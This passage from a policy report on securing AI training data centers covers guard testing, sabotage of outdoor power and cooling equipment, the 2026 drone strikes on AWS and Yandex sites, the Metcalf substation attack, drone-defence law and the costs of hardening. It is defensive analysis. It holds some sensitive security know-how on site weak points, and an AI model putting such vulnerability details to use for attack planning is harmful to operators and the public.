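The SL5 standard does not forbid sharing, since it allows a Black Zone and a Red Zone in the same building. A company that can't rent the whole building should at least have its own solid walls, vestibule, loading area and technicians. It should also ask for a lease that requires the landlord to announce new neighbours and lets the company leave if one is unacceptable. A landlord with plenty of customers may refuse, which is another reason to settle these terms before signing.

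### Covert tests of guards

Badge checks and searches depend on people doing repetitive work carefully, and covert tests can show whether they do. In 2024, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to carry batons, pepper spray and multi-tools with knives into 14 federal buildings. Contract guards missed these prohibited items in about half of 27 attempts. In 2009, GAO investigators carried bomb components into all ten federal buildings they tested and assembled the devices inside.

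GAO did not choose the buildings at random, so these results can't be generalized to all federal guards. Even if it had, missing half of 27 items would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

GAO's tests are an even weaker guide to how often guards at a data center would find hidden items. Guards at a federal building screen many strangers for weapons coming in, while guards at a data hall see the same technicians every day and look mainly for storage devices going out. Data hall guards have more time for each search, but they may go easy on people they know, and a drive that holds terabytes can be the size of a stick of gum. The tests still justify some caution, and a company that hasn't tested its own guards would be unwise to assume that an exit search catches more than half of hidden drives.

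The tests should cover the whole visit. A tester could arrive with an expired work order, open the wrong rack in front of an escort, or present a part whose serial number doesn't match. Guards who never find anything tend to stop looking carefully, so regular tests also help keep them alert. Hiding one decoy drive a week would give them something to find and give the company about 50 test results a year.

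## Sabotage of power and cooling equipment outside the hardened building

An attacker can stop a training run without entering the building, because much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors. Transformers, generators and cooling units stand in yards and on roofs, often with one fence between them and the public. Rules for secure rooms don't cover this equipment because it holds no model weights, so an operator can follow all of them and still have the whole site shut down by damage in the yard.

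### Why secrecy rules do little for outdoor equipment

ICD 705 is meant to protect secrets and to make any break-in leave visible signs. Those signs are of little use when someone wrecks a transformer, because the damage is obvious without them.

Builders can't extend the directive's six-sided perimeter to the yard either, because cooling units need free airflow and generators need air and an exhaust. Alarms and guards still help, but in terms of the earlier detection example, guards who are 300 seconds away can't stop an attacker who is 80 seconds from the outdoor equipment, even if the first sensor works perfectly.

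Theft and sabotage also call for opposite designs. Every extra copy of a secret has to be guarded, but a second transformer is among the best protections against losing the first. An owner who fears sabotage therefore has to limit damage and shorten repairs as well as keep attackers away. According to Mint's *Decoded*, summarising the views of Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact, and repairs may have to wait for scarce parts.

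### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A third facility, in Bahrain, was damaged without a direct hit. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. In a status update that month, the company also said that the fire department had cut the power and shut off the generators while putting out a fire, so the generators could not supply backup power.

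AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain a second zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months.

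AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a statement reproduced in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Such redundancy works well when failures are accidental and rarely coincide, but an enemy can attack a second zone while the owner is still repairing the first.

### Attacks on Ukrainian and Russian data centers

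Between 23 September and early October 2026, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. One site in a Kyiv exhibition center closed completely on 1 October because of equipment damage.

The hosting company MiroHost also lost its Kyiv data center, but only about one customer in 20 was affected. Stokel-Walker attributes the limited impact to computing capacity the company had reserved in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia before the attack (*Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*).

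Ukrainian drones then hit three of the five large data centers of Yandex, Russia's leading AI company. The first strike, on 8 October, started a fire at Sasovo and shut down a site with tens of thousands of servers, according to Daily Sabah's *Drone hits data center of Russia's 'Google' in 1st for Ukraine war*. The next day, drones disabled several modules of a 63 MW site in Kaluga. A strike on 11 October shut down the site in Vladimir.

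IPinfo's *The Internet Brief #1* reports that after the Sasovo and Vladimir sites went offline, the share of Yandex Cloud's internet addresses that answered IPinfo's checks fell to about 30 percent of normal. This measurement doesn't depend on either government. Drones also damaged a partly built data center belonging to the bank Sberbank, which said its services were unaffected, and, on 18 October, a data center belonging to the internet company VK.

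It is less certain whether the attackers meant to hit Yandex's servers. The Sasovo site occupies part of a former machine-tool factory whose owner supplies defence companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* described the intended target in Kaluga as unconfirmed. The intent makes little difference to an operator's planning, because a neighbour that attracts attacks also puts the operator's site at risk.

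The three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its AI models were in Sasovo and Vladimir, and accounts conflict on whether they were damaged. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, which relies on an investigation by the outlet T-Invariant, reported that cooling systems had drawn soot into the servers and that cleaning them could take up to six months. Yandex later said that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it was moving them to new sites, according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026).

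Yandex knows the condition of its own machines but also has a reason to reassure customers. It gave no date for restarting them. Moving three undamaged supercomputers suggests that their old buildings are unusable or too dangerous. The soot is at least plausible, because *Infrastructure updates* (Puzyrevskiy) describes a newer Yandex site near Vladimir where outdoor air cools the racks all year. A sealed hall with liquid cooling would take in much less smoke.

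By November, Yandex had recovered 97.16 percent of the affected customer data and given up on the rest, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

Saboteurs have also attacked the grid far from any war. On 3 January 2026, arsonists damaged high-voltage cables in Berlin, cutting power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, some of them until 7 January. A data center with working generators and enough fuel could have kept running through the outage.

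In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt AI site under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. The strike did not occur, according to Help Net Security. The last part of this section describes the consequences of the threat.

In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes an executive at Salute, which sells guards and other services to data centers, describing "an incredible uptick" in enquiries. This is evidence that customers are worried, though the executive has a commercial interest in saying so. No attack on a US data center comparable to those in the Gulf or Russia appears to have come to light. Wartime strikes by states with military drones provide little evidence of how likely such an attack is in the United States, but they do show how long repairs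 can take.

### Metcalf and the US grid rule

The best-known attack on US grid equipment took place at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, on 16 April 2013. Attackers cut nearby telecommunications cables and damaged 17 transformers with rifle fire from outside the substation's fence. Investigators have never publicly identified the attackers. The utility, PG&E, avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million.

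The fence made no difference because nobody tried to cross it. Spare capacity elsewhere in the grid prevented a blackout, but a data center that depends on one substation has no equivalent spare capacity.

In response, federal regulators ordered a new standard, CIP-014, and approved it in November 2014. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, limited it to the most critical transmission substations and the control centers that operate them. A substation first has to pass a size test, which those operating at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more pass automatically. Those between 200 and 499 kV pass if they connect to at least three other substations at 200 kV or more and their lines total more than 3,000 points. A 230 kV line counts for 700 and a 345 kV line for 1,300.

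Grid engineers then study what would happen if the substation were lost. The remaining requirements apply only if the loss could make the grid unstable, split it uncontrollably or set off a chain of failures. If so, the owner must assess the threats to the substation, write a security plan and have outsiders review both. CIP-014 does not prescribe particular walls, cameras or response times.

Most data center substations fall outside the standard. One fed by two 345 kV lines scores 2,600 points and connects to at most two other substations, so it fails both parts of the size test. A larger one may pass, but the engineers' study covers the stability of the grid and doesn't count the loss of a single customer, however valuable. The standard also applies to transmission owners, and a company that owns a substation only to supply its own buildings usually isn't one. A utility's switching station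 next to a campus can be covered if it passes both the size test and the study.

In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers. NERC then considered widening the criteria that determine which substations its physical security standard covers, but recommended in April 2023 that they stay as they were. More of the substations that serve gigawatt data center campuses may eventually qualify, because a campus that size could disturb the grid by suddenly disconnecting. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of data center load to disconnect within moments, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down.

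Some operators now build their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government. They can then choose the walls and guards, but they also become responsible for protecting the equipment, and no federal security rule defines what they must do. As of April 2026, the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted security requirements specific to data centers.

### What each defence can stop

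None of the common measures protects outdoor equipment against every kind of attack.

| Measure | What it helps against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-off distance | Vehicles and explosions at the fence | Gunfire and drones |
| Screening walls | Gunfire, flying fragments and a view from the road | Attacks from above |
| Overhead nets and screens | Observation from the air and some light drones | Heavy drones and missiles |
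| Spare transformers | A long wait for a replacement | The initial outage |
| Separate supply routes | Damage at one point | Damage at several points |
| On-site generation | Loss of the grid | Damage to the generators or their fuel supply |
| Drone detection | Surprise | The drone itself |

Distance works well against explosions because their pressure falls quickly. At twice the distance, an explosion has to be about eight times as large to produce the same peak pressure. Barnett and Wilson, two British security consultants, list stand-off distance among the decisions that are much easier to correct before construction starts.

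**Screening walls** protect transformers well because transformers need only modest airflow. Cooling units are harder to screen because they need much more. Removing 100 MW of heat, as in the earlier example, with air moving at 2.5 metres per second takes about 3,300 square metres of open area, equal to a gap 5 metres high and 660 metres long. A solid wall close to the fans would block too much air, so designers have to set it back or use angled slats that block a straight line of sight but let air through.

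**Spare transformers** save the most time. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers of large power transformers waited 128 weeks on average. If five transformers feed a site with no margin and one is destroyed, a fifth of the chips could stand idle for almost two and a half years. With a matching spare nearby, the wait might be a few weeks. The spare has to suit the site's voltages and connections, which is easier if every transformer on the campus has the same design. It should also be far enough from the others to survive the same attack. At Metcalf, the utility repaired the damage in 27 days, much faster than replacing 17 transformers with new ones from the factory.

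Barnett and Wilson warn that **supply routes** that look independent on a diagram may depend on the same physical infrastructure, and that a well-guarded site may rely on a substation or fibre route miles away with far weaker protection. An owner should trace each power and fibre route on the ground, including the bridges and trenches, until the routes no longer share anything that one attack could destroy. The cables that carry alarms from a remote substation should be traced in the same way.

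**On-site generation** can replace grid power for as long as the fuel lasts. A diesel generator burns about 0.26 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 500 MW load needs about 3.1 million litres a day, or about 90 large tanker trucks. Deliveries on that scale are manageable for a day or two but very hard to sustain through repairs as long as those at Metcalf. Gas turbines don't need fuel trucks, but they make the site dependent on a pipeline and add outdoor machinery.

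Some training sites have less backup power than older data centers. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generators or battery-backed supplies for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable enough. Leaving them out is a sensible saving if the main danger is a storm or a worn-out part, but the grid's past record doesn't show how it would perform in a deliberate attack.

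### Detecting drones and the legal limits on stopping them

Stokel-Walker describes drone detection systems that combine radar, cameras and radio sensors. Radio sensors alone would miss some newer drones, which send out no radio control signals. Birds set off radar and cameras work poorly in fog, so these systems produce the same nuisance alarms as sensors at the fence.

If radar detects a drone 2 km away flying toward the site at 100 km/h, the site has 72 seconds of warning. Staff can take shelter in that time, and an automatic system could close air intakes and start saving the training run. Guards on the ground can do little to stop the drone, and the law restricts them further.

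US federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shoots down or damages one may commit a serious crime. Communications law also prohibits private jammers, because they block phones, emergency radios and navigation signals too. Radar and cameras are generally lawful for detecting drones, but four federal agencies warned in a 2020 advisory that a sensor that intercepts a drone's communications may violate wiretapping laws.

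Only certain federal agencies could lawfully disable drones in the United States until December 2025, when Congress gave similar powers to trained state and local police but not to private operators. A campus can ask the police to station a trained team on site when the threat is high, but a team that has to drive from town won't arrive within 72 seconds.

These limits are reasonable in peacetime, because a falling drone or a stray bullet can hurt someone outside the fence. Most drones near a data center also probably belong to hobbyists or photographers. In wartime, defence against drones becomes the state's job. The UAE is considering interceptors and electronic jamming for its AI sites, and in August 2026 Russia's president gave the state power to take over critical infrastructure it considers poorly protected from drones.

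Private companies can install nets and screens to protect outdoor equipment from drones. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification body, recommends them around generators and ventilation units. They don't break aviation law because they don't interfere with a drone until it hits them. They offer little protection against a large military drone or a missile.

### What a training run loses in an outage

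Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. If it saves one every hour and the power fails at a random moment, the run loses half an hour of work on average. Operators are used to interruptions, since faults stopped Meta's Llama 3 run almost eight times a day.

The idle time afterwards costs far more. On Epoch AI's cost assumptions, a 500 MW site represents about $19 billion of investment. If the owner spreads that evenly over five years, each day is worth about $10 million:

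| Length of outage | Value of idle site |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes of repeated work | $0.2 million |
| 27 days, as at Metcalf | $280 million |
| Six months | $1.9 billion |

These figures leave out the damaged equipment and any lead that the company loses to rivals.

How much of the site stops depends on what the attacker damages. If one of the model site's 34 halls stops and the software can continue on the other 33, a 90-day run takes about 93 days. If the attacker damages a substation that feeds every hall, the whole run stops, even though the repair may be smaller. Equipment that many halls share should therefore have the strongest walls and be the first priority for spares.

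AWS and Yandex have both permanently lost data that was stored in only one place, and a laboratory that keeps its checkpoints only in the hall where it trains could lose months of work the same way. A full checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is roughly 14 terabytes, which could be copied to another site over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 19 minutes.

A thief could use a fast outgoing link to steal the model. The SL5 standard limits outgoing bandwidth for this reason and has larger transfers carried on encrypted drives. If a courier takes a copy away once a day, the company loses an average of 12 hours of training when the site is destroyed, worth about $5 million. That loss is acceptable if it keeps the link closed, but the company also has to guard the courier and the second storage site, and it needs spare chips elsewhere before it can resume training.

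### Spreading chips over several sites

After the Iranian attacks, officials began to revise the UAE's plan to build 5 gigawatts of AI capacity on one campus in Abu Dhabi, according to six anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would go ahead with added protection. The rest would probably be spread across the country, with some halls underground or inside mountains. The changes aren't final, and G42, the company in charge, said work was going as planned.

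Dispersal limits what one attack can destroy. With five equal sites, the loss of one takes away 20 percent of the capacity. But one training run that needs all five sites stops when any of them fails, unless its software can continue without the missing one. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of a major attack in a given year. The chance that at least one suffers an attack is then:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

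Spreading a training run across sites has made a stoppage almost five times as likely if the run can't adapt to losing a site. Long-distance links between sites can also fail, and dispersal may make it harder to use the chips as one supercomputer, according to KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*. The safest arrangement against sabotage is for each site to run its own jobs and be able to take over another site's jobs from a checkpoint.

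The chance of theft is calculated the same way. If all five sites hold complete weights and each has a 2 percent chance of a successful theft, the chance that the weights are stolen is also 9.6 percent. A thief has to succeed at only one site, and no software can make up for the weakest one, whereas stopping all the work would require sabotaging every site. Each extra site also brings its own technicians, deliveries, doors and openings.

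Distance between sites also helps only if the attacker can't reach them all. Yandex's three supercomputers were independent machines at two sites, and drones hit both sites within four days. A source familiar with the company's systems said Yandex could cope with losing one data center, would have serious trouble after losing two and might lose core services after losing three, according to UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

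A laboratory can reduce the conflict by training its most valuable model at one heavily guarded site, keeping an encrypted checkpoint at a second site and the keys at a third, and reserving its other campuses for work that doesn't use those weights. After an attack, it would move the checkpoint and keys to another hall, which must already meet the same security standard. Until then, that hall can run less sensitive jobs if the laboratory controls access as strictly as if the weights were already there.

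## What the added security costs in money, time and operations

Any cost estimate for a hardened training campus has to start from what ordinary data centers spend on security and what governments pay for secure offices. Neither is much like a 500 MW training site, so most of the figures need adjusting. The adjustments below are rough but good enough to separate expensive measures from cheap ones.

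### What operators spend now

Many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical security, according to Dunton, and some of the largest builders spend under 1 percent. An older rule of thumb was 1 to 1.5 percent. Dunton's chart of a typical budget includes land, power and cooling but no servers, so the percentages probably exclude server costs.

The Security Industry Association, which published these figures, represents companies that sell security products and benefit if owners think they are spending too little on security. Dunton consulted manufacturers, installers and operators but doesn't describe a survey or say how many sites the figures cover, so the figures are best read as an informed impression of the industry.

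Dunton also writes that builders often cut security first when money is short, though less often at data centers than elsewhere because the cuts may cause the owner to fail an audit. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, reports that the price of an Oracle campus in Michigan rose from $7 billion in 2025 to $16 billion in April 2026. A security budget of 5 percent of the higher price would be $800 million, less than a tenth of the increase.

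### From secure offices to data halls

The table lists the main public figures and how well they scale.

| Item | Cost | Use for a data hall |
|---|---|---|
| SCIF construction | $350 to more than $1,000 per square foot | Fair, after removing what the hall would cost anyway |
| Radio shielding | Adds about 80 percent of the cost of a basic office | Poor, because offices need few pipes and small power filters |
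| Guard post staffed all day | About $530,000 a year, at an assumed $60 an hour | Good |
| Government secure data center | About $23 million per MW in Utah, without computers | Poor, because the price covers much more than security |

Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for SCIF construction. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Small SCIFs cost more per square foot because some costs hardly depend on size. For example, halving the area of a 600-square-foot room doesn't halve its price (Adamo Security, *The top factors and applications that increase the price of building a SCIF*). A data hall is large, so the lower prices are probably the better guide.

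These are prices for complete rooms. A company deciding whether to harden a hall needs the extra cost, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) estimates as a multiple of the cost of a basic office. For a US SCIF of at least 50,000 square feet, the multiples are:

- without radio shielding: 0.7 for construction and 0.8 for security staff during the work
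- with radio shielding: 1.4 for construction and 0.9 for security staff

If a basic office now costs $400 per square foot, hardening adds $600 per square foot without shielding and $920 with it. These figures are based on guidance that expired in 2014, and they include the cost of supervising the builders, a step the current manual does not require in the United States. The guidance is still useful because it shows that supervision can cost as much as the stronger walls.

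The cost of hardening depends more on the size of the secure area than on whether it is shielded. If each of the model site's 5,000 racks needs 50 square feet, including aisles and network rooms, the secure area is 250,000 square feet, and hardening it costs $150 million without shielding or $230 million with it. If the secure area also includes offices, corridors and plant rooms and reaches a million square feet, the cost rises to $600 million without shielding or $920 million with it.

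The shielding figure is almost certainly too low for a data hall. At 415 volts, the 34 halls would need about 5,440 power filters, which would add $54 million at an assumed $10,000 each. Shielding every rack would probably cost more than shielding the halls, because an enclosure for a liquid-cooled 100 kW rack may have to be custom-built. At an assumed $50,000 each, 5,000 enclosures would cost $250 million.

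American companies that build abroad would probably pay more if they followed the overseas rules. In the Army's examples, security staff for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF cost $227 per square foot in the United States and $530 in a friendly foreign country.

A guard post needs about five people to cover every hour of the year. Twenty posts would cost $10.5 million a year at the assumed rate. The number of posts depends on the number of gates and the distances between buildings, so a campus with twice the power doesn't necessarily need twice the guards.

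The government data center in the table is the US National Security Agency's site in Utah, which reportedly cost about $1.5 billion for 65 MW, roughly twice what Epoch AI assumes per megawatt for the buildings and plant of an AI site. But the Utah site has large offices and extensive backup systems, and nobody outside the government can tell how much of the difference is due to security.

Tighter rules could make all these figures too low. In 2009, when ICD 705 was about to replace the previous rules, slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, cited an industry study estimating that the average SCIF would cost 24.2 percent more under the new directive. Area Development expected the next revision to add protection against emanations, which is already one of the most expensive parts of a SCIF.

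### What a month of delay costs

If security work delays the opening of a campus, the delay can cost more than the walls. The table compares the two costs, assuming investors expect a 10 percent annual return. The first column uses the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the others use the figure of $38 billion per gigawatt from its cost model.

| | 1 GW, hub estimate | 1 GW, cost model | 500 MW model site |
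|---|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | $44 billion | $38 billion | $19 billion |
| Buildings, plant and other costs except computing | $14 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Security at 1 percent of buildings and plant | $140 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Security at 5 percent of buildings and plant | $700 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| One month of delay | $367 million | $317 million | $158 million |

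Raising the model site's security budget from 1 to 5 percent costs $240 million, as much as a delay of six and a half weeks would cost.

The calculation includes interest on the whole campus, which assumes the company has already paid for the chips. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction. If the delay comes earlier and only the $6 billion for buildings and plant is tied up, each month of delay costs $50 million.

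A delay costs more if the company could have sold the computing time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, modeled a commercial 100 MW data center over 12 years. A three-month delay reduced the data center's value by $178 million, and a one-year delay reduced it by $543 million, or more than 5 percent. Scaled up to 500 MW, the three-month delay would cost about $300 million per month.

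In the model by Phillips-Robins and his co-authors, 100 MW of new chips earn nearly $200 million a month, but a delay loses less than that because it mostly postpones the revenue. The result depends on their assumptions that each Nvidia GB200 rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. They call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. For a laboratory that uses the chips to train its own models, a delay means losing time against its rivals rather than rental revenue.

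A month of delay at the model site therefore costs between $50 million and $300 million, depending on how much the company has already spent and what it would have done with the chips.

### Which measures delay the opening

A security measure delays a campus only if other work has to wait for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, and they describe the grid connection as the biggest problem for most operators. If the walls take two extra months to build but the site is still waiting for power when they are finished, the extra work raises the project's cost without delaying its opening.

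| Measure | Likely effect on the opening date |
|---|---|
| Fences, cameras and guards | Little, because crews can install or hire them alongside other work |
| Stronger walls and sealed openings | Little if they are in the first drawings, but possibly months if added later |
| Shielded halls and power filters | Serious if custom parts arrive late or the shield fails its test |
| Limits on who may build | A slower pace throughout the project |
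| Vetting of technicians | Serious if too few have passed when the first hall is ready |
| Final approval | Serious if finished halls stand idle while they wait |

The cost of limiting who can work on the site is easy to underestimate. Plante Moran and Adamo Security both say that citizenship rules shrink the supply of contractors, and Adamo Security warns that they can affect the schedule as well as the price. If a smaller workforce made a 24-month project 5 percent longer, the extra five weeks would cost the model site about $190 million, more than the unshielded walls. A company could avoid much of this cost by applying the limits only to finish work.

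Final approval can cost even more. If government accreditation began only after construction, the usual minimum of 12 months would cost $1.9 billion in interest alone. A company that accredits its own halls could inspect them during construction and need perhaps two more weeks once each is finished, a delay that would cost about $73 million for the whole site. This saving is the strongest financial argument for self-accreditation, despite the conflict of interest.

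Vetting can start long before the halls are ready. If vetting takes six months and the company pays 90 technicians $75,000 each while they wait, it spends $6.8 million. A finished hall that stands empty costs $4.7 million a month, so hiring early saves money if it prevents a delay of more than about three weeks in two halls.

### Running costs

Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including gradual chip replacement. At that rate, the model site would cost about $4.25 billion a year, or $485,000 an hour. Replacing the chips every three years instead of every seven nearly doubles the estimate. The table compares some security burdens with the site's cost.

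| Burden | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 20 posts staffed all day | $10.5 million |
| Second person on repair visits | 45 more technicians at $150,000 each | $6.8 million |
| Investigations | Ten a year, each stopping the site for six hours | $29 million |
| Weekly repairs | 1 percent of chips idle | $43 million |
| Slower approval of code | 5 percent less useful work from the chips | $213 million |

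Wages are a small part of the added cost. Holding repairs for a weekly visit costs far more, because chips sit idle, than having technicians work in pairs. Shredding every failed chip would cost nearly $1 billion a year, more than everything in the table combined.

The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an incident. If stopping the machines to search for a possible intruder costs $485,000 an hour, a manager will be tempted to keep them running, so the person who can order a stop should not be responsible for the training schedule.

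Slower approval of code is the largest and least certain item in the table. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside a Weight Enclave, so a researcher who changes a line of code there has to wait for tests and a signature before running the program again. Experiments on the wider protected network help less with problems that appear only when thousands of chips run the real model. Data from outside also waits in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review anything the software flags.

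A laboratory under these rules also loses much of the flexibility of cloud computing:

- It can't rent spare chips elsewhere for a few weeks when a project needs more, because the other site would need a Red Zone and vetted staff.
- Two sites that train one model together might have to exchange results once a day on physical drives, a speculative example from Thiergart and colleagues.
- Chips on a network with no outside connection can't answer customers' questions during a gap between training runs.

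At the prices in the Carnegie model, selling all the computing time on 500 MW of chips would earn about $1 billion a month. A company that would otherwise have sold a tenth of that time gives up about $100 million a month, while a laboratory that needs every chip for its own research loses no sales revenue.

### Whether security slows development too much

The main objection to heavy security concerns competition. The think tank IFP accepts that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals don't. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that the gap can grow because a company that gets its chips earlier can build a better model, win more customers and use the model to help develop the next one. They are writing about power and permits, not security, and elsewhere they suggest that allied countries could share security standards for data centers. Even so, their figures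 are the best available support for the objection.

IFP wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Its essay, by someone who helped write RAND's 2024 report, argues that having this option doesn't in itself slow AI development. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their plan to switch to SL5 within six months.

This is convincing for research and design, which cost little, but less so for operations, because the code approvals, escorts and closed network would all take effect at once when the laboratory switched, probably when the race was closest. A company that wants a real option to switch would have to practise, for example by running one hall under the full rules for a few months and measuring how much work it loses.

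Security is arguably cheap relative to the value of what it protects. A security budget of 5 percent of the cost of buildings and plant is only 1.6 percent of the model site's total cost, because computing equipment accounts for most of the total. By comparison, the cost of insuring $100 million of property in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million after the war with Iran began, according to one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Their own war scenarios assume annual premiums of 0.5 to 1 percent of the investment, which would be $95 million to $190 million for the model site. Two or three years of such premiums would pay for the walls, but the comparison is limited because walls don't stop missiles and a site in Texas doesn't pay war premiums.

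A break-even calculation shows where the two sides actually disagree. Suppose the theft of a model would cost its owner $10 billion, and the security measures have to pay for themselves in five years:

| Measures | Cost over five years | Reduction in the chance of theft needed |
|---|---|---|
| Construction at 5 percent | $300 million | 3 percentage points |
| The same, with guards, paired technicians and weekly repairs | $600 million | 6 percentage points |
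| The same, with 5 percent less useful work | $1.7 billion | 17 percentage points |

A company that expects a major state to target it could easily justify the costs in the first two rows. To justify the third, it would need more confidence that an attack is coming and that the measures would stop it. Nobody has measured either probability, and the $10 billion figure is a guess. People who disagree about SL5 may therefore differ only on how much the rules would slow researchers down, and not on the price of walls.

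The owner's loss also excludes harm to others. IAPS argues that companies are likely to invest too little in security because they don't bear all the harm from a breach, which can also damage national security and other companies. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness for use in a war. The weakness doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to pay to find it.

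### Who should pay

IFP proposes that the government pay for the most secure sites. Its plan starts with a feasibility study for an SL5 data center, followed by small pilot facilities that run finished models, and then full-scale sites. The government would own the full-scale sites and private partners would help operate them, much as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. IFP puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars. One gigawatt of AI capacity costs $38 billion to $44 billion without special security, so most of that money would probably go to the buildings and chips that any AI data center needs.

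IAPS asks for much less. It wants governments to fund research that companies neglect, such as how to stop AI chips from leaking signals, and suggests two new programme managers at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Another form of public support costs the company nothing. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* argues that building in the United States lets American intelligence and security services help protect the models.

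Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose general subsidies for data centers, such as cheap electricity and tax cuts, because they would spend scarce public money on an industry that is already profitable. They accept public support for scarce grid equipment where the market has failed. The harm that a stolen model does to others is a market failure of the same kind, so their position is consistent with some public spending on security.

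They also propose faster permits for companies that meet public goals, such as paying for grid upgrades. A government could add security to those goals. Opening a month earlier is worth $50 million to $300 million to the model site, so getting a permit a few months sooner could pay for hardened halls without any subsidy. This works only where permits are holding up the project, and somebody independent would have to check that the company had built what it promised.

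It is probably fairest for companies to pay for their own walls, guards and technicians, since these protect the companies' own property and cost little compared with the chips. Public money is better spent on work every site can use, such as measuring emanations from current AI racks, testing barriers and sharing intelligence about attackers. A government-owned site makes most sense when the government itself needs a protected model and will accept slower work to get it.
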